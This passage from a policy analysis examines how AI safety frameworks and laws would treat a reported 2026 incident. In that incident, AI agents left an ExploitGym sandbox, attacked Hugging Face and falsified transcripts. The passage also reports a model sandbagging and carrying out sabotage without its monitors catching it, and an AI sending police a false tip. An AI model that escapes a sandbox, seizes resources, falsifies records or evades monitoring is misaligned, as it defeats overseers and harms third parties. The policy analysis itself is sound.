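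OpenAI did not answer the critics directly. It told Nolan that a review was under way and did not reply to Platformer, which had asked the same question. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, reports that the company had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High and not Critical. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra, which had no part in the attack, as its first Critical model. This implies that the research model behind most of the attack did not reach Critical. OpenAI has described that model as comparable in scale to Sol. Neither announcement compares the events of July with the company's two definitions.

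Its evidence about Astra gives some idea of where it sets the threshold. In expert-led tests, Astra built an attack that took control of a computer when the browser opened a web page. It also combined several flaws in a well-defended operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control. By that standard, the July attack probably didn't meet the first definition, because it depended on persistence as much as skill. The Astra tests don't show whether it met the second, which concerns strategy more than the quality of individual exploits.

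### What a halt meant in practice

A Critical rating in July might not have changed OpenAI's behaviour much. The company shut down the main research model and paused some training anyway, and it did not restart its largest training run until 28 August. A Critical rating would have turned these voluntary decisions into commitments.

Astra was the better test of the rule. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, and it paused only the Astra work that did not yet meet its new security requirements. It also required monitoring whenever Astra used tools. OpenAI estimated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring used computing power equal to about 20% of the amount being monitored. Astra went on sale on 3 September, two days after OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating.

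The rule's wording allowed this because it requires development to stop only until OpenAI itself has "specified" adequate safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique of the 2025 version, had already complained that OpenAI hadn't worked out its response to Critical abilities. Under the framework, a group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision, with no outside approval required.

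Competition can also weaken the threshold. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI said it would consider releasing a model it rated Critical if a rival had already released a similar one.

Astra also shows how little the research categories require. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the day Astra was released, reported that the model was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes carried out requested sabotage without OpenAI's internal monitors catching it.

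OpenAI pointed out that these results came mostly from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This is a fair argument about how likely the model is to misbehave. But the ability to evade monitoring grew from one model to the next, and the framework sets no level at which that growth alone would stop a release.

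OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It had also split up the team that judged whether its models posed catastrophic risks. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reports that senior staff in other teams took over the work, divided by subject, so no single team now has an overall view. These teams could easily miss an ability that matters mainly in combination with others, as autonomy does in OpenAI's framework.

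### The AI Kill Switch Act and its exception for tests

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House on 23 July. It would require large AI companies to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their models, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so after a serious incident. A company that defied an order could face fines of up to $20 million a day. Lieu argued that the government lacked this power in June, when it used an export rule against Anthropic and its only choices were to do nothing or cause a worldwide shutdown.

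The bill doesn't mention AGI. It covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power, and companies that earn at least $500 million a year from such a system. They would have to report four kinds of incident within 15 days of becoming aware of them:

- a model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- its unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage;
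- it conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

All four count only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The sponsors cited the Hugging Face attack when they introduced the bill, but their draft is dated 13 July, three days before anyone outside Hugging Face knew of the intrusion.

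Without that exception, the attack would almost certainly have been reportable, because the agents pursued a goal that OpenAI did not intend and some tried to falsify records of their actions. With the exception, it probably would not have been, because ExploitGym was a structured test. One could argue that the test ended when the agents left their sandbox, since the bill defines red-teaming as taking place "in a controlled environment". But the bill also exempts "other" structured testing, without requiring a controlled environment. Hugging Face's lawyers could still argue that its servers were never part of any test.

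The Secretary could update the bill's definitions of the companies and technology it covers, but not its definition of an incident. If that definition proved too narrow, a court or Congress would have to address it.

The events of May were much less harmful but might have been easier to report, because they happened during training, which is not red-teaming and not obviously structured testing. Agents were leaving one another notes and reaching the internet, and an OpenAI team noticed around 26 May. If the bill had been law and these events had counted as a loss of control, a report would have been due by about 10 June, a month before the break-in.

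The duty would have done little to speed up reporting of the attack. OpenAI identified its agents on 20 July, which would have made a report due by 4 August, and it went public on 21 July. The harmful delay came earlier, while OpenAI was still unaware of the breach, as Forlini (2026) emphasises in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. A deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of a breach gives it no incentive to look for one. The bill would require an off switch but not monitoring.

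The exception for tests is useful because researchers routinely provoke models into lying or resisting shutdown, and a duty to report every case would create too much paperwork for the government and discourage testing. A narrower exception could cover only tests whose effects stay within the test. A lie told in a simulated office would then remain exempt, while the July attack, Anthropic's break-ins and the pressure on a real software maintainer during AISI's tests would not.

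### Loss of control in California and the European Union

In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework covers loss of control alongside cyberattacks, weapons and harmful manipulation.

California's SB 53, a law from September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. These incidents include a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

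SB 53 also has a narrower exception for tests, which exempts deception only in an evaluation designed to elicit it. ExploitGym tests hacking, not whether a model will deceive its developer, so the exception probably wouldn't cover the falsified transcripts. OpenAI could still argue that the alterations were trivial and did not make a catastrophe more likely.

The EU's code of practice, also from 2025, describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Its long list of possible sources of risk for developers to consider includes long-horizon planning and evading human oversight as abilities, and collusion with other AI systems as a propensity. Shevlane and colleagues made the same division in 2023. The code covers all three concerns without referring to a general level of intelligence. A developer that follows it must also report a serious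 cybersecurity breach involving its model within five days of learning of it.

It is disputed whether any of this applies to a test. The EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Lawyers can argue for a broad exemption because OpenAI never planned to sell the main July model and meant to keep the test in a sandbox. The case for a narrow exemption is that some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released by the time it disclosed the attack, and that the test reached the real world.

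The exclusion for real-world testing suits planned trials better than accidents. If accidents remain exempt, a company will have the fewest duties towards the models it knows least about. If they don't, some ordinary laboratory work could fall under the Act whenever a sandbox fails. Covering accidents seems more acceptable, because isolated tests would remain exempt and a company can reduce its exposure by isolating its tests better.

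### When a trait describes a chess program

A ban needs more precise wording than a duty to report, because it stops the product altogether. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in Congress in September 2026, would apply to systems with certain "precursor" traits as well as to superintelligence itself. The magazine Reason objected that this would outlaw AI that people already use. A ban limited to superintelligence would need a test for superintelligence, which is at least as hard to define as AGI. Listing earlier signs instead risks covering ordinary software.

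A law restricting any AI system that "plans over many steps" would cover AlphaZero, which does so whenever it considers a line of chess moves. It would also cover a phone's route planner, which chooses perhaps 40 turns in order and works out a new sequence when the driver misses one, and a coding agent that repairs a website. The law would treat all three alike, though only the coding agent could damage somebody else's computer.

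A rule based on an AI system's abilities might apply only if the system can also act on outside systems without a person approving each step. It might be limited further to cases where those actions could cause serious damage.

| System | Plans over many steps | Can act on outside systems unapproved | Could cause serious damage there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program | Yes | No | No |
| Route planner on a phone | Yes | No, the driver decides | No |
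| Coding agent in a sandbox | Yes | Not if the sandbox holds | Only if it gets out |
| Coding agent with a company's passwords | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The third row is the difficult one. The July agents officially had no internet access, so a rule about the access a company *grants* would not have covered them. A rule about the access an agent could *obtain* would have, but applying it requires knowing how good the agent is at escaping, so the rule would still depend on ability.

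The combined rule also leaves out some harmful systems. Claude Haiku 4.5 needed almost no planning to send the Philadelphia police a false tip, and the Q-learning programs that raised prices did not plan ahead. Competition law or ordinary access controls would suit those cases better than a general AI law.

It still covers many useful products. Companies give coding agents passwords every day, and a ban on everything in the last row would prove Reason's point. Requiring companies to log those agents' actions and have someone review the alarms would be much easier to justify. Whether a definition is too broad therefore depends heavily on what the rule requires, and a ban needs a far narrower definition than a monitoring requirement.

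Size thresholds like those in the AI Kill Switch Act are another way to exclude chess programs. These thresholds are easy to check, but they would also exclude a cheap model that is good at hacking. Models have been getting cheaper for a given level of ability.

### Grading incidents instead of models

The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, has developed an alternative that grades what AI systems have done, on a scale from Level 0, normal operation, to Level 5, a fundamental breakdown of control. This approach does not require anyone to certify a model's abilities in advance. The institute uses "indicators" for behaviours that would be worrying if they occurred, such as deception or acquiring resources without permission, and "indications" for documented cases of them.

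IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (6 August 2026) places the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's break-ins and AISI's case at Level 2. Incidents reach that level when they move from a test environment into real systems and several indications point to the same indicator, which in these cases was unauthorised acquisition of resources. IST considers AISI's case the most worrying because it also involved deception and manipulation. In all the incidents, developers had switched off some safety filters, nobody was monitoring in real time, and the agents had some route to the internet.

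IST counts an incident as real once it affects real systems, even if it began in a test. The AI Kill Switch Act's exception is unclear on this point, so IST's approach would be a useful model for rewriting it. A graded scale could also support graduated responses, which Rep. Ted Lieu's office presents as one of the bill's main purposes. A low-level incident might lead to a report and extra monitoring, and a high-level one to a shutdown.

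The scale can't prevent the first serious incident, because it grades only what has already happened. It is also coarse: a malicious package that was online for about an hour received the same grade as an attack by hundreds of cooperating agents. The grade also depends on what companies disclose. IST made its assessment three weeks before the detailed reports on the July attack, when the public knew little about how the agents had divided the work or altered their transcripts. Any law that used such levels would need to specify who may inspect the records, and how soon.
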